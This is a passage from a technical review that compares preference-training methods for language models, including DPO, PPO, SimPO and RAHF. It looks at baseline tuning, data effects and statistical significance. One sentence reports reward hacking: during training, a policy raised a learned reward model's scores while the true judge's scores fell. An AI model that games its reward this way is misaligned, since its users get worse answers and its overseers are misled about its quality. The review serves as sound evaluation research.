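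| RLOO | learned reward model | 57.3% | 52.6% |
| Online RPO-bwd | learned reward model | 57.3% | 52.9% |

At 8 billion parameters, RLOO beat DPO by about 7 points with the true judge and lost by about 13 with the learned reward model. During training with the learned reward model, its scores kept rising while the true judge's scores fell, a pattern known as reward hacking.

Neither comparison is quite fair. With the true judge, the online methods got a reliable score for every new answer, while DPO had only the original labels. Getting that many scores from human annotators would be impractical. With the learned reward model, the online methods may have been at a disadvantage because Sun and colleagues did not investigate how best to train it. They tuned DPO's β but describe no search over the reward model's settings. Ivison and colleagues' PPO models did slightly better than DPO using reward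 models learned from the same pairs, so a learned reward model doesn't have to fail this badly.

The experiment also shows that a noisy benchmark can hide real progress. During DPO training, the true judge's scores rose clearly, but MT-Bench scores fluctuated too much to show a clear trend.

### When the pairs do not match the model

DPO can also fail because the answers in its preference pairs are unlike those its starting model would write. Xu and colleagues studied this with the SafeRLHF dataset, whose pairs have separate labels for safety and helpfulness. They marked the more helpful answer as chosen if both answers were safe, and the safer one otherwise. Their starting model was a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 fine-tuned on Alpaca, a general instruction dataset.

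The table gives the share of safe answers and a helpfulness score relative to Beaver, the model released with the dataset. Each row with a plus sign adds a change to the row above it.

| Training | Safe answers | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on Alpaca only | 41.6% | −2.62 |
| DPO | 55.4% | −4.19 |
| + SFT on SafeRLHF's safe answers before DPO | 71.8% | −1.62 |
| + removing pairs with two unsafe answers | 80.8% | 2.46 |
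| + removing pairs with two safe answers | 95.8% | −2.86 |
| Iterative DPO, four rounds | 99.9% | −2.96 |
| PPO | 99.5% | 1.69 |
| PPO after SFT on SafeRLHF's safe answers | 99.6% | 4.47 |

SFT on matching data raised DPO's safety rate by 16.4 points. Iterative DPO, which used new answers from the fine-tuned model, reached a safety rate of 86.7% after one round and 99.7% after two.

The reason for the mismatch problem is that the DPO loss covers only the answers in the pairs. When training takes probability away from a rejected answer, the loss doesn't determine which other answers gain it. Xu and colleagues illustrate this with three possible answers, A, B and C. The reference model gives A and B a probability of 0.5 each and never writes C, and the only preference pair ranks A above B. If the trained model gives A probability a and B probability b, the loss is

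L = log( 1 + (b/a)^β )

The loss reaches its minimum whenever b is zero and a is positive. A model that writes A 10% of the time and C 90% of the time therefore has the same loss as one that always writes A, even though nobody has judged C. PPO could not produce the first model, because its KL penalty for writing C would be infinite.

Real language models give every answer some probability, so the problem is less extreme in practice. In a simulation with eight prompts and eight answers, DPO raised one answer's probability from 0.11 to 0.23 even though that answer was missing from the data. SFT on the dataset's answers reduces the mismatch between the model and the data, and so does sampling new answers from the model to use as data.

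The effects of filtering probably have a simpler explanation. In a pair with two unsafe answers, the chosen one is still unsafe, and DPO may make that answer more likely. Pairs with two safe answers are the only ones labeled for helpfulness, so filtering them out removes the training signal for helpfulness.

Xu and colleagues' main comparison sets PPO against the 95.8% version of DPO, which uses both filters. With only the first filter, DPO would have looked much less safe but more helpful than the main PPO run. That PPO run also lacked the extra SFT that DPO had. With the same SFT, PPO was more helpful than every version of DPO and almost as safe as the safest one. PPO therefore still has an advantage when the choice of starting model is fairer, but the size of that advantage depends heavily on the data given to DPO.

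### Which part of the data matters to DPO

Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, asked whether DPO depends more on the chosen answers or on the rejected ones. For a given prompt, let p⁺(y) be the probability that y is drawn as the chosen answer and p⁻(y) the probability that it is drawn as the rejected one. If the two draws are independent, then in a pair made up of y and y′, the probability that y is the chosen answer is

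σ( log [ p⁺(y)/p⁻(y) ] − log [ p⁺(y′)/p⁻(y′) ] )

DPO predicts the same probability using β · log (π/π₀) in place of log (p⁺/p⁻). Its loss is lowest when the two predictions agree, so the optimal model is

π(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) · [ p⁺(y)/p⁻(y) ]^(1/β)

DPO favors answers that are more common among the chosen than among the rejected. With β = 0.1, an answer twice as common among the chosen as among the rejected gets a weight of 2¹⁰, or 1,024, though training normally stops long before reaching this optimum. The formula for this weight treats chosen and rejected answers symmetrically, so the claim that chosen answers matter more rests mainly on experiments.

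In the largest of these, Pan, Cai and colleagues trained Tulu 3 8B on 41,633 UltraFeedback prompts. A reward model ranked five answers to each prompt as worst, low, medium, high or best. The scores are length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, averaged over three seeds.

| Chosen answer | Rejected answer | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Worst | 25.8% |
| Medium | Worst | 26.7% |
| High | Worst | 30.9% |
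| Best | Worst | 36.5% |
| Best | Low | 34.5% |
| Best | Medium | 34.2% |
| Best | High | 33.6% |

Improving the chosen answers raised the win rate by 10.7 points, while changing the rejected answers moved it by only 2.9. In another test that kept the chosen answers fixed, widening the reward gap between them and the rejected answers added at most 1.4 points.

SFT on the best answers alone reached 35.8%, compared with 12.7% for the starting model and 36.5% for DPO. Imitating good answers thus gave almost all of DPO's gain on this benchmark, although DPO did better on other tests, such as TruthfulQA (62.2 against 57.1). If the chosen answers used to train a new method are better than those used for its baselines, its developers should also report SFT on those better answers, because the usual SFT row gives the score before the model has trained on them.

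In an earlier study, Ivison and colleagues built three sets of 10,000 UltraFeedback pairs from answers by strong, middling and weak models. DPO's overall scores were similar on all three, at 57.3, 58.1 and 57.5. Pan, Cai and colleagues may have found a larger effect of answer quality because theirs was largest on AlpacaEval, which has little weight in Ivison and colleagues' overall score. In the four rows where Pan, Cai and colleagues used the worst answer as the rejected one, GSM8K varied by less than 2 points.

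The choice of labeler can change which method wins. In *Towards Improved Preference Optimization Pipeline*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) had an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model write five answers to each UltraFeedback prompt. They formed preference pairs with either the reward model ArmoRM or a Llama judge that compared two answers at a time and kept the winner for the next comparison. The table shows AlpacaEval 2 win rates with Mixtral, an open model, as the judge.

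| Source of labels | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM | 58.1% | 65.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72.9% | 66.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 73.1% | 85.3% |

SimPO led by 7 points with ArmoRM's labels, trailed by 6 with the small Llama judge, and led by 12 with the large one. Chen and colleagues tuned every method and suggest that earlier papers may have reported weak baselines because researchers underestimated how much tuning matters. Their search ranges allow up to 16 settings for DPO and 48 for SimPO, but this difference can't easily explain why the order changed twice.

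DPO's 15-point improvement may be specific to this benchmark. On Arena-Hard, the same change of labels raised DPO's score by less than 1 point. The language model that produced the labels may also favor the same kinds of responses as the language model used as the judge, which would exaggerate the gain.

### Data differences to look for in a comparison

When Ivison and colleagues cut three datasets to 60,908 preference pairs, DPO's overall score fell by 1.1 points on StackExchange, 0.8 on Nectar and 0.3 on HH-RLHF. These losses are similar in size to PPO's lead over DPO in their main comparison. A method trained on a full dataset could gain as much over a baseline trained on a subset.

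PPO's reward model needs the same check, because its training data may include preference pairs that DPO's does not. Experimenters can easily miss this when they download a finished reward model.

A baseline score copied from an older paper often comes from a different SFT model. Ivison and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model scored 61.3 after SFT alone, higher than their best DPO model built on the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2.

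PPO can train on prompts without labeled answers, which ordinary DPO can't use. This is an advantage of PPO, but a paper should report it separately from the effect of the algorithm. With prompts from GSM8K's training set and a 70B reward model, PPO raised the GSM8K score from 46% to 62%. The best result with general UltraFeedback prompts was 58%.

Extra prompts can also weaken a PPO baseline. Adding mathematics and coding prompts lowered the 13B model's overall score by only 0.4 points with the 70B UltraFeedback reward model, but lowered the Llama 3 model's score from 65.8 to 58.9.

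The source of the prompts also affects DPO's results. Sun and colleagues compared prompts from real users with synthetic ones. The real prompts gave a higher win rate on held-out user prompts (70.5% against 67.3%), while the synthetic ones did slightly better on AlpacaEval's prompts (73.3% against 71.6%).

**Answers sampled from the trained model.** Some new methods collect fresh answers from the model during training, while their DPO baseline uses a fixed dataset. Pan, Cai and colleagues changed their data so that the model itself wrote 10% of the rejected answers. DPO's AlpacaEval 2 win rate rose from 34.5% to 39.4% when the chosen answers were good, but only from 25.8% to 27.7% when they were poor.

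Repeated sampling can have a much larger effect. Sun and colleagues ran three rounds of iterative DPO on the 8-billion-parameter model, using labels from the true judge. The win rate against the SFT model rose from 68.0% to 76.1% and then to 83.0%, higher than either online method reached in a single round. The later rounds also used additional prompts and labels, so the gain did not come from fresh answers alone.

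DPO can train on any set of preference pairs, whichever method produced them. If a new method generates its own pairs, its developers can also use them to train a DPO baseline from the same starting model. If the new method's gain over DPO disappears in that test, the gain came from the data.

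## DPO variants compared after equal tuning

Researchers have published dozens of variants of the DPO loss, and later studies compared many of them. The variants' reported leads over DPO tend to shrink when DPO gets a wider hyperparameter search, though they don't always disappear.

### The leads reported for SimPO and RainbowPO

SimPO is the best-known variant. Its loss, with the target margin γ, is

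L = −log σ( (β/|y⁺|) · log π(y⁺|x) − (β/|y⁻|) · log π(y⁻|x) − γ )

Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) compared SimPO with DPO on four starting models. The base models had gone through SFT on UltraChat, a dataset of conversations, and then trained on preference pairs from UltraFeedback. The instruct models trained on preference pairs made from their own answers.

| Starting model | AlpacaEval 2, DPO | AlpacaEval 2, SimPO | Arena-Hard, DPO | Arena-Hard, SimPO |
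|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, base | 15.1% | 21.5% | 10.4% | 16.6% |
| Mistral 7B, instruct | 26.8% | 32.1% | 16.3% | 21.0% |
| Llama 3 8B, base | 18.2% | 22.0% | 15.9% | 23.4% |
| Llama 3 8B, instruct | 40.3% | 44.7% | 32.6% | 33.8% |

(AlpacaEval 2 scores in this section are length-controlled win rates unless the text says otherwise.)

SimPO won all eight comparisons against baselines that Meng and colleagues had also tuned. They warn that earlier papers may have underestimated the importance of tuning and reported weak baselines, so they searched four learning rates separately for every method. For the Llama base model, they picked the sampling temperature that suited DPO and used it for all methods. Of the seven variants besides SimPO, only R-DPO, which adds a length penalty, beat DPO on AlpacaEval 2 for any of the four models.

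The hyperparameter search still favored SimPO, because it covered 48 configurations of SimPO and only 12 of DPO. Meng and colleagues tried four learning rates for each method, combined with three values of β for DPO, and with two values of β and six of γ for SimPO. If all settings were equally good, picking the best of 48 instead of the best of 12 would increase SimPO's lead by about 0.6 standard deviations of the noise in a configuration's score.

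The range of β probably matters more. The lowest β tried for DPO was 0.01, although Meng and colleagues saw that a smaller β could raise AlpacaEval 2 scores on the Mistral base model. In later searches on similar models, DPO did best with β between 0.003 and 0.005.

Much of SimPO's lead over DPO on the Mistral base model also depends on its extra setting, the margin γ. With γ at zero, SimPO scored 16.8%, only 1.7 points above DPO. But on the Mistral instruct model, setting γ to zero only reduced SimPO's lead from 5.3 points to 4.1.

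Liao and colleagues report the same four AlpacaEval 2 scores for DPO, to the decimal, in their comparison of methods that adapt β. They probably copied the scores, and such copying can spread one under-tuned baseline across several papers.

Chen and colleagues repeated the warning about weak baselines in almost the same words later in 2024. Their Mistral results show why it matters who trained the baseline. SimPO beat DPO by 11.8 points with ArmoRM's labels, but both scores came from publicly released models. When Chen and colleagues trained both methods themselves, using labels from two Llama judges, DPO won by 3.0 and 6.7 points. The change of labels may explain some of this reversal too.

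Chen and colleagues' search was also uneven, with 144 configurations for CPO, another variant, and 16 for DPO. CPO beat DPO by 10 points in one of their Llama comparisons, whereas it had trailed DPO by 3 to 11 points in Meng and colleagues' table. But the two papers used different losses under the name CPO, because Chen and colleagues' version includes SimPO's length averaging and margin.

In *RainbowPO*, Zhao, Winata and colleagues (2025) combined parts of several DPO variants into a method of the same name. They sorted the changes in more than ten variants into seven components and tested them on Llama 3 8B Instruct. They first trained every method for one pass over the data, then trained three methods for three passes and adjusted the settings of DPO and SimPO further.

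| Method | One pass | Three passes |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 38.0% | 43.7% |
| SimPO | 48.0% | 48.4% |
| RainbowPO | 48.1% | 51.7% |

More training and tuning raised DPO's score by 5.7 points and SimPO's by only 0.4, which cut SimPO's lead from 10.0 points to 4.8. Most of the remaining lead comes from the correction for answer length. DPO's answers were about 24% longer, and without the correction SimPO won 44.6% of comparisons and DPO won 43.9%.

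RainbowPO's lead over DPO fell less, from 10.1 points to 8.0. Zhao and colleagues built it in steps from a DPO model that scored 41.9%. Length averaging raised the score to 44.3%, a modified reference model to 47.5%, a change in the learning rate's warm-up to 48.5%, and a weight based on the reference model's uncertainty to 51.7%. That DPO model scored 1.8 points below their best one, and the warm-up is a training setting, not part of the loss.

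Zhao and colleagues show that SimPO is the same as length-averaged DPO with an imaginary reference model that gives every chosen answer the same margin over the rejected one. Their modified reference model mixes this imaginary model with the real one, and it led to better scores than either alone. Adding a margin to ordinary DPO lowered its scores.

To keep the search manageable, Zhao and colleagues added one component at a time and tuned only the settings it affected most, generally with the learning rate fixed. They used AlpacaEval 2 both to choose these settings and to score the final model, so some of RainbowPO's lead may be specific to that benchmark. They tested only one starting model.

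### Eight losses under one search

Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026) ran a much broader search in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*. They compared DPO with seven variants: IPO, SimPO, ORPO, APO-Zero, NCA, Cal-DPO and ASFT. For each method, they tried at least six values of β and, with a few exceptions, four learning rates. The whole study took about 651 GPU-days.

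ORPO and ASFT first needed some changes. Both normally combine SFT and preference training in a single stage, and neither has a β. They score an answer by its log-odds:

s(y) = log[ p / (1 − p) ],  where p = π(y|x)^(1/|y|)

Here p is the typical probability of one token in the answer. Gorbatovski and colleagues ran SFT separately, dropped the SFT term from the loss and multiplied the scores by β:

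ORPO:  L = −log σ( β·s(y⁺) − β·s(y⁻) )

ASFT:  L = −log σ( β·s(y⁺) ) − log σ( −β·s(y⁻) )

Moving SFT out of ORPO's loss and into a separate stage raised its AlpacaEval 2 score on Llama 3.1 8B from 14.8% to 24.1%, slightly above DPO's 23.4%. When ORPO started from the SFT model but kept its SFT term, it scored only 13.4%. Meng and colleagues used this last version, which may explain much of why ORPO scored 6 points below DPO on their Llama base model.

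Tuning β also raised win rates. On TL;DR, a Reddit summarization task, ASFT gained 43.4 points and ORPO gained 7.0 compared with β = 1 at the best learning rate. ASFT reached 87.2%, so its win rate with β = 1 was at most about 44%, not far above the SFT model's 35.6%. A new method would easily have beaten a baseline of ASFT with its standard loss on this task. On AlpacaEval 2 with the 8-billion-parameter model, tuning β added 8.3 points for ASFT and 3.5 for ORPO.

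The table shows each method's best result. The TL;DR scores are for a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2. The number of settings is calculated from the published search ranges for the 8-billion-parameter model.

| Loss | Settings tried, 8B | TL;DR, 3B | AlpacaEval 2, 3B | AlpacaEval 2, 8B | Mean of top three settings, 8B | Arena-Hard, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 18 | 91.2% | 11.43% | 26.82% | 26.16% | 19.0% |
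| IPO | 18 | 91.4% | 11.24% | 28.18% | 27.07% | 19.1% |
| SimPO | 7 | 91.6% | 10.56% | 27.65% | 26.99% | 21.5% |
| ORPO | 24 | 90.2% | 10.67% | 28.25% | 25.67% | 20.9% |
| APO-Zero | 28 | 92.6% | 10.36% | 23.15% | 22.52% | 17.3% |
| NCA | 36 | 91.8% | 10.33% | 23.21% | 22.51% | 15.1% |
| Cal-DPO | 24 | 91.4% | 10.62% | 23.19% | 22.75% | 15.2% |
| ASFT | 24 | 87.2% | 10.63% | 20.82% | 20.26% | 13.5% |

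On summarization, seven of the eight methods scored within 2.4 points of each other. The test had 500 posts, so each win rate has a standard error of about 1.3 points, and scores above 90% leave little room for a better method to score higher. The 3-billion-parameter model's chat scores were also close. But at 8 billion parameters, each of the first four methods in the table scored higher than all of the last four on both chat benchmarks.

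### Pairwise and pointwise losses

The first four losses are pairwise: they depend only on the difference between the scores of the chosen and rejected answers. The last four are pointwise, with one term that raises the chosen answer's score and another that lowers the rejected answer's score.

Suppose β is 1, the chosen answer scores 3, and the rejected answer scores 1. The ORPO loss is −log σ(2), or about 0.13, and the ASFT loss is −log σ(3) − log σ(−1), or about 1.36. If both scores drop by 2, the difference between them is unchanged, so the ORPO loss stays the same. The ASFT loss falls to about 0.63, even though the model separates the two answers no better.

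The same contrast appears in the gradients. For a pairwise loss, the derivatives with respect to the two scores, s⁺ and s⁻, always add up to zero, so shifting both scores by the same amount doesn't change the loss. For ASFT with β = 1, they add up to σ(s⁺) + σ(s⁻) − 1, which is usually not zero.

At 8 billion parameters, the pairwise losses beat the pointwise losses by an average of 5.1 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 4.9 on Arena-Hard. More searching can't explain the gap, because the pairwise losses had 67 configurations in total and the pointwise losses had 112. The search range might explain some of it. The pointwise losses APO-Zero, NCA and Cal-DPO all did best at the lowest learning rate tried, 3 × 10⁻⁷, and might have improved at a lower one. The pairwise losses DPO and IPO did best at the highest, 1 × 10⁻⁶, so a wider range might have helped them too.

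Gorbatovski and colleagues used a permutation test to check the grouping of losses into pairwise and pointwise. There are 70 ways to label four of the eight losses pairwise and the other four pointwise. At 8 billion parameters, the actual labels gave the largest lead of all 70 on each of four chat scores, so p = 1/70, or about 0.014, for each score. At 3 billion, they did so on only two of the four. On Mistral 7B, every pairwise loss beat every pointwise one on both AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard.

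The losses in the two groups also differ in other ways, so a cleaner test keeps the score fixed and changes only whether the loss is pairwise or pointwise. Gorbatovski and colleagues ran this test on mathematics problems with the scores from two further variants, AlphaPO and a version of f-DPO. With the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, the AlphaPO score gave an average accuracy of 31.6% in a pairwise loss and 29.2% in a pointwise one. The f-DPO score gave 28.4% and 27.5%. At 7 billion parameters, the differences were only 0.2 and 0.3 percentage points.

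Their explanation is that a model may give high scores to both answers to one prompt and low scores to both answers to another. Pointwise losses push the model to remove this prompt-level bias, which takes up capacity it could have used to rank answers. Pointwise and pairwise losses should therefore do about equally well on very easy tasks, where the model has enough capacity for both, and on very hard tasks, where it has too little to remove the bias. Pairwise losses should do better at intermediate difficulty.

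One test of the idea used a tiny network that ranked pairs of numbers, with both scores raised by the same amount for half of the prompts. All the losses gave equally accurate rankings without this bias. The pairwise losses were more accurate with the bias when the network had three hidden units, but the gap disappeared when it had more than four.

This shows that the mechanism can work, but the evidence from language models is weaker. The trained 8-billion-parameter models kept more prompt-level bias under pairwise losses, while the 3-billion-parameter results were mixed. Gorbatovski and colleagues also have no independent measure of difficulty, so the theory could fit many patterns of results. They count summarization as easy and chat as hard for the 3-billion-parameter model, and chat as intermediate for the 8-billion-parameter model.

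The ranking also depends on the starting model. When SFT used only 3% of the UltraChat data, ASFT beat ORPO and SimPO. Gorbatovski and colleagues reused the settings they had found with full SFT, so some methods may have been badly tuned for the weaker starting model.

### Whether any variant still beats DPO

Gorbatovski and colleagues conclude that, after tuning, every method performs about as well as DPO or worse. Their 8-billion-parameter results support a weaker claim, since DPO scored lowest of the four pairwise losses on both benchmarks. ORPO scored 1.4 points higher than DPO on AlpacaEval 2, and SimPO scored 2.5 points higher on Arena-Hard.

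These leads could be noise. The standard error of each AlpacaEval 2 score is about 0.8 points, and the Arena-Hard confidence intervals overlap. ORPO's lead also depends on a single good configuration. When scores were averaged over each method's top three settings, ORPO was 0.5 points below DPO. But IPO and SimPO were still 0.8 to 0.9 points ahead of DPO, even though SimPO's search covered only one learning rate.

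On mathematics, DPO had the highest average at both model sizes, although ORPO was within 0.01 points of it at 14 billion parameters. So no variant beat DPO consistently, but the chat results can't rule out a small advantage for some of them. On Mistral, one difference between pairwise losses was too large to attribute to evaluation noise. SimPO scored 22.3% on Arena-Hard, while IPO scored 15.9%.

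A comparison with Meng and colleagues' Llama results suggests how the wider search affected DPO. Both groups used UltraChat for SFT and UltraFeedback for preference training, but Gorbatovski and colleagues used the newer Llama 3.1 and had a better SFT model.

| AlpacaEval 2, Llama 8B base | SFT | DPO | SimPO | SimPO's lead over DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meng and colleagues | 6.2% | 18.2% | 22.0% | 3.8 |
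| Gorbatovski and colleagues | 10.3% | 26.8% | 27.7% | 0.8 |

DPO's gain over SFT rose from 12.0 points to 16.6, while SimPO's rose only from 15.8 to 17.4. On Arena-Hard, SimPO's lead over DPO fell from 7.5 points to 2.5. The best β for DPO in the newer study was 0.003, less than a third of the lowest value that Meng and colleagues tried. The different starting models may account for part of the change. A wider search also doesn't always close the gap. In *Pre-DPO*, SimPO still had a large lead over DPO on the Qwen base model.

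### Rankings that change with model size

Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, instead gave the methods fixed settings. Li implemented 51 training algorithms in one framework and tested about half of them in some 240 runs. The runs started from Qwen2.5 Instruct models, and the preference pairs came from those models' own answers to GSM8K's training problems.

The table shows accuracy on GSM8K's test problems. The main columns count an answer only if it is in the expected format, while flexible scoring also accepts other formats.

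| Method | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | 7B, flexible scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 19.6% | 31.2% | 10.7% | 75.8% | – |
| SFT | 34.0% | 54.4% | 18.4% | 76.4% | 80.3% |
| DPO | 34.0% | 49.1% | 14.4% | 83.9% | 85.0% |
| IPO | 34.5% | 52.2% | – | 81.4% | 83.1% |
| KTO | 33.8% | 51.2% | 15.3% | 80.2% | 82.5% |
| SimPO | 26.1% | 38.7% | 6.9% | 85.8% | 81.0% |

SimPO was the worst of these methods at the three smaller model sizes and the best at 7 billion parameters. Li presents this reversal as a main finding and notes that answer format contributes to it, but format may explain most of it. With flexible scoring, SimPO drops from first to fourth at 7 billion parameters, 4 points behind DPO. Format also dominates the results at 3 billion parameters, where the starting model scores 62.9% with flexible scoring and 10.7% without.

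The differences barely carried over to other tests. At 1.5 billion parameters, the accuracies of SFT, DPO, KTO, SimPO and a version of GRPO spanned 19.3 points on GSM8K but only 0.5 points on MATH, a set of harder problems.

### Twenty variants and a corrected threshold

Li also trained DPO and 19 alternatives at 1.5 billion parameters, with five random seeds each. DPO averaged 49.8% on GSM8K. ORPO scored 4.1 points higher (p = 0.013), and DPOP, which penalizes the model for making chosen answers less likely, scored 3.9 points higher (p = 0.019). SimPO scored 11.5 points lower than DPO (p < 0.0001).

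A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the two methods were equal. With the usual threshold of 0.05, if all 19 variants equaled DPO and the tests were independent, the probability of at least one false positive would be 1 − 0.95¹⁹, or about 62%. Li therefore used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of comparisons, giving 0.05/19, or about 0.0026. ORPO and DPOP do not meet this stricter threshold, so SimPO's deficit is the only significant result.

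Li concludes from this that changing the loss makes a negligible difference. But a test can miss a real difference when there are few runs and they vary a lot. The published averages and standard deviations give a 95% confidence interval for ORPO's lead of about 1.3 to 6.9 points. At the corrected threshold, the interval widens to roughly −2 to +10, which includes both zero and gains that developers would want. To show that two methods are practically equal, the whole interval would have to lie within a range too small to matter, such as one point either way.

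Li states that five seeds give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 1 point, or 0.8 standard deviations. A standard calculation puts that chance at only about 20%, even without the correction. If a variant's scores are as spread out as DPO's were, the true difference would have to be around 8 points for an 80% chance of passing the corrected threshold.

Li discovered that a bug had made the training data arrive in the same order for every random seed. In 12 of the 20 methods, the final training loss was identical across all five seeds, yet every method's accuracy varied between seeds. The evaluation involved no random sampling, so identical models should have given identical answers. It is therefore unclear what some of the standard deviations measure, and the p-values depend on them.

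After fixing the bug, Li retrained SFT, DPO, IPO, KTO and SimPO at this size with three seeds each. Their order stayed the same, but DPO's standard deviation fell from 2.3 points to 0.6. If DPO had varied that little in the main comparison, ORPO's lead would have passed the corrected threshold. IPO led DPO by 3.2 points in the new runs, up from 2.6 in the main comparison, so at least some of the differences may be real.

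Li did not tune the variants separately. The stated policy was to use each method's published defaults, but SimPO ran with β = 0.1 and γ = 0.5, while Meng and colleagues recommend a β of 2.0 to 2.5. SimPO's target gap between the average log-probabilities of the two answers is γ/β. With Li's settings, the gap is 5, so to reach it, a typical token in the chosen answer would have to be e⁵, or about 148, times as likely as one in the rejected answer. With the settings Meng and colleagues chose for their four models, the ratio is between 1.1 and 2.2. Bad tuning therefore probably explains the one significant result in Li's comparison.

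DPO had no hyperparameter search either, so the comparison covers 20 methods at fixed settings and can't show which loss is best after tuning. It also relies on one person's implementation of every loss, so a coding error could be mistaken for a weak method. Two variants, SPPO and Cal-DPO, had abnormally high training losses but still scored above DPO. An independent replication would help distinguish the effects of the methods from those of the code.

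Tuning every variant would have been feasible at this model size, although Li argues that it would have required too many runs and probably wouldn't have changed the conclusion. The 100 runs took about 30 GPU-hours, so trying nine settings for each of the 20 methods would take about 54. Retraining the best setting of each with five new seeds would take another 30, for a total of 84 GPU-hours, compared with about 235 for the whole study.

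## Baselines in papers that align models through hidden states

A DPO variant shares most of its settings with DPO, so its developers often tune both methods together. A hidden-state method has its own settings, such as which layers to change and how strongly, and tuning those does not improve the DPO baseline. Papers on these methods therefore need separate tuning for their baseline.

Representation alignment from human feedback (RAHF) is an early method with enough published detail to check. Liu, Wang and colleagues proposed it in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Preferences through Representation Engineering* (2023) and redid the experiments for a 2024 revision. In the revision, RAHF beat DPO by 3 to 4 points on AlpacaEval, and PPO scored far below SFT.

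### How RAHF works

RAHF builds on representation engineering, in which Zou and colleagues (2023) looked for patterns in a model's activations that correspond to concepts such as honesty, then shifted the activations along those patterns. A model without preference training may have no clear internal pattern for "an answer people prefer", so both versions of RAHF first have to create one.

RAHF-SCIT trains one model with two instructions, one describing a good, honest assistant and the other a bad, dishonest one. Training makes preferred answers more likely under the good instruction than under the bad one, and does the reverse for dispreferred answers. RAHF-Dual instead trains two models with ordinary SFT, one on the preferred answers and one on the dispreferred answers.

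Next, the program runs the same prompt and answer through the network twice, once with each instruction. In RAHF-Dual, the good instruction goes to the good model and the bad instruction to the bad one. The program then subtracts the hidden states token by token, which gives a difference vector, v, for each token at each chosen layer. Both runs have to use the same answer because the tokens of two different answers don't line up.

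In the last step, a LoRA adapter learns to reproduce the shift in the starting model. Its loss is the mean squared error

L = ‖ A_adapter − ( A_base + α · v ) ‖²

A_base is the hidden state of the starting model, A_adapter is the hidden state with the adapter switched on, and α sets the size of the shift. If one number in the hidden state is 0.40 and the difference is 0.03, α = 5 gives a target of 0.40 + 5 × 0.03 = 0.55. Liu and colleagues used α = 5 and changed every second layer from 10 to 20 in Llama 2 7B, which has 32 layers.

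### The reported scores

The starting model was Llama 2 7B fine-tuned on HH-RLHF, and the preference pairs came from UltraFeedback. One baseline, HIR, also trains a model with opposite instructions but has no hidden-state step. The last column averages six tests with fixed answers, including GSM8K and TruthfulQA.

| Method | AlpacaEval 1 | MT-Bench | Six fixed-answer tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on preferred answers | 73.48% | 4.772 | 55.94 |
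| HIR | 61.81% | 4.541 | 55.39 |
| PPO | 44.69% | 4.784 | 56.22 |
| DPO | 83.68% | 5.678 | 56.50 |
| RAHF-Dual | 86.98% | 5.736 | 56.58 |
| RAHF-SCIT | 87.44% | 5.506 | 57.27 |

These are win rates on the older AlpacaEval against text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model from 2022. They are not corrected for length, so longer answers could account for part of any gap. The ranking also depends on the benchmark. RAHF-SCIT has the highest AlpacaEval score but scores below DPO on MT-Bench, while RAHF-Dual scores slightly above DPO on all three measures.

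The comparison with SFT is easier to trust than the one with DPO. The good model in RAHF-Dual has the same training settings as the SFT baseline, so the 13.5-point gap between RAHF-Dual and SFT on AlpacaEval is a reasonable estimate of what the later steps add. DPO needs its own settings, and choosing them poorly affects only DPO's score.

### One configuration for DPO

Liu and colleagues report a single DPO configuration, with a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵, β = 0.1, three passes over the data and a LoRA adapter. The learning rate is 40 times the one Ivison and colleagues chose, but adapters usually need higher rates than full training, so the difference alone doesn't suggest a mistake. Their β is the default from the original DPO paper. In most later searches on models of this size, a smaller β worked better, although Mahadik and colleagues' best value on UltraFeedback was the highest they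 tried.

Liu and colleagues changed the starting model and the preference data between the two versions of their paper, and they adjusted RAHF to the new setup but left DPO nearly as it was. The 2023 version took its preference pairs from HH-RLHF. In the revised version, DPO kept its learning rate, β and number of passes, and only its batch size changed, from 64 to 128. For RAHF-Dual, the adapter's learning rate fell from 3 × 10⁻⁴ to 9 × 10⁻⁶. The revised recipe also trains that adapter on only the first 64 tokens of each answer, because later tokens lowered performance.

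DPO's starting point is also unclear. Liu and colleagues write that every method started from the same base model, but that DPO's reference model was the one trained on preferred answers. If both statements are true, DPO did not start from its reference model, as it usually does.

RAHF also had more data than DPO. Liu and colleagues divided the UltraFeedback training set into three parts. DPO trained on the first, which RAHF also used to learn preferences. RAHF then trained its adapter on the second. Multiplying the batch size by the number of steps gives 8,000 further examples for RAHF-SCIT and 20,000 for RAHF-Dual. This stage needs only prompts and answers, not preference labels. But UltraFeedback includes those labels, so DPO could have trained on the second part too.

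### RAHF's own sensitivity to settings

Liu and colleagues also tried other values of α and other layers. The table gives the AlpacaEval scores.

| α | Layers | RAHF-Dual | RAHF-SCIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 to 20 | 86.98% | 87.44% |
| 1 | 10 to 20 | 73.74% | 70.28% |
| 10 | 10 to 20 | 70.67% | 67.50% |
| 5 | 2 to 12 | 58.32% | 62.40% |
| 5 | 20 to 30 | 26.93% | 76.25% |

DPO's single configuration, at 83.68%, beats eight of these ten. If another paper had used RAHF as a baseline with α = 1 or α = 10, RAHF would have looked 10 to 16 points worse than DPO.

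The sweep used the same 805 instructions as the main result, so Liu and colleagues could have chosen the settings by their test scores, but some evidence suggests they didn't. They attribute α and the layers to Zou and colleagues' earlier work, and the 2023 version already used the same values. They also kept α = 5 for the six fixed-answer tests, although α = 10 would have raised RAHF-SCIT's average from 57.27 to 57.72.

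Reporting the best of several noisy runs also inflates the score negligibly here, because the second-best setting is at least 11 points behind in both columns. The bigger concern is that RAHF ran close to its best setting, while DPO's best setting is unknown.

### Chance and tuning as explanations of the lead

A win rate p measured on n prompts has a standard error of about √( p(1 − p)/n ). With 805 prompts, this is 1.30 points for DPO and 1.17 for RAHF-SCIT. Treating the two errors as independent gives a standard error for the difference of

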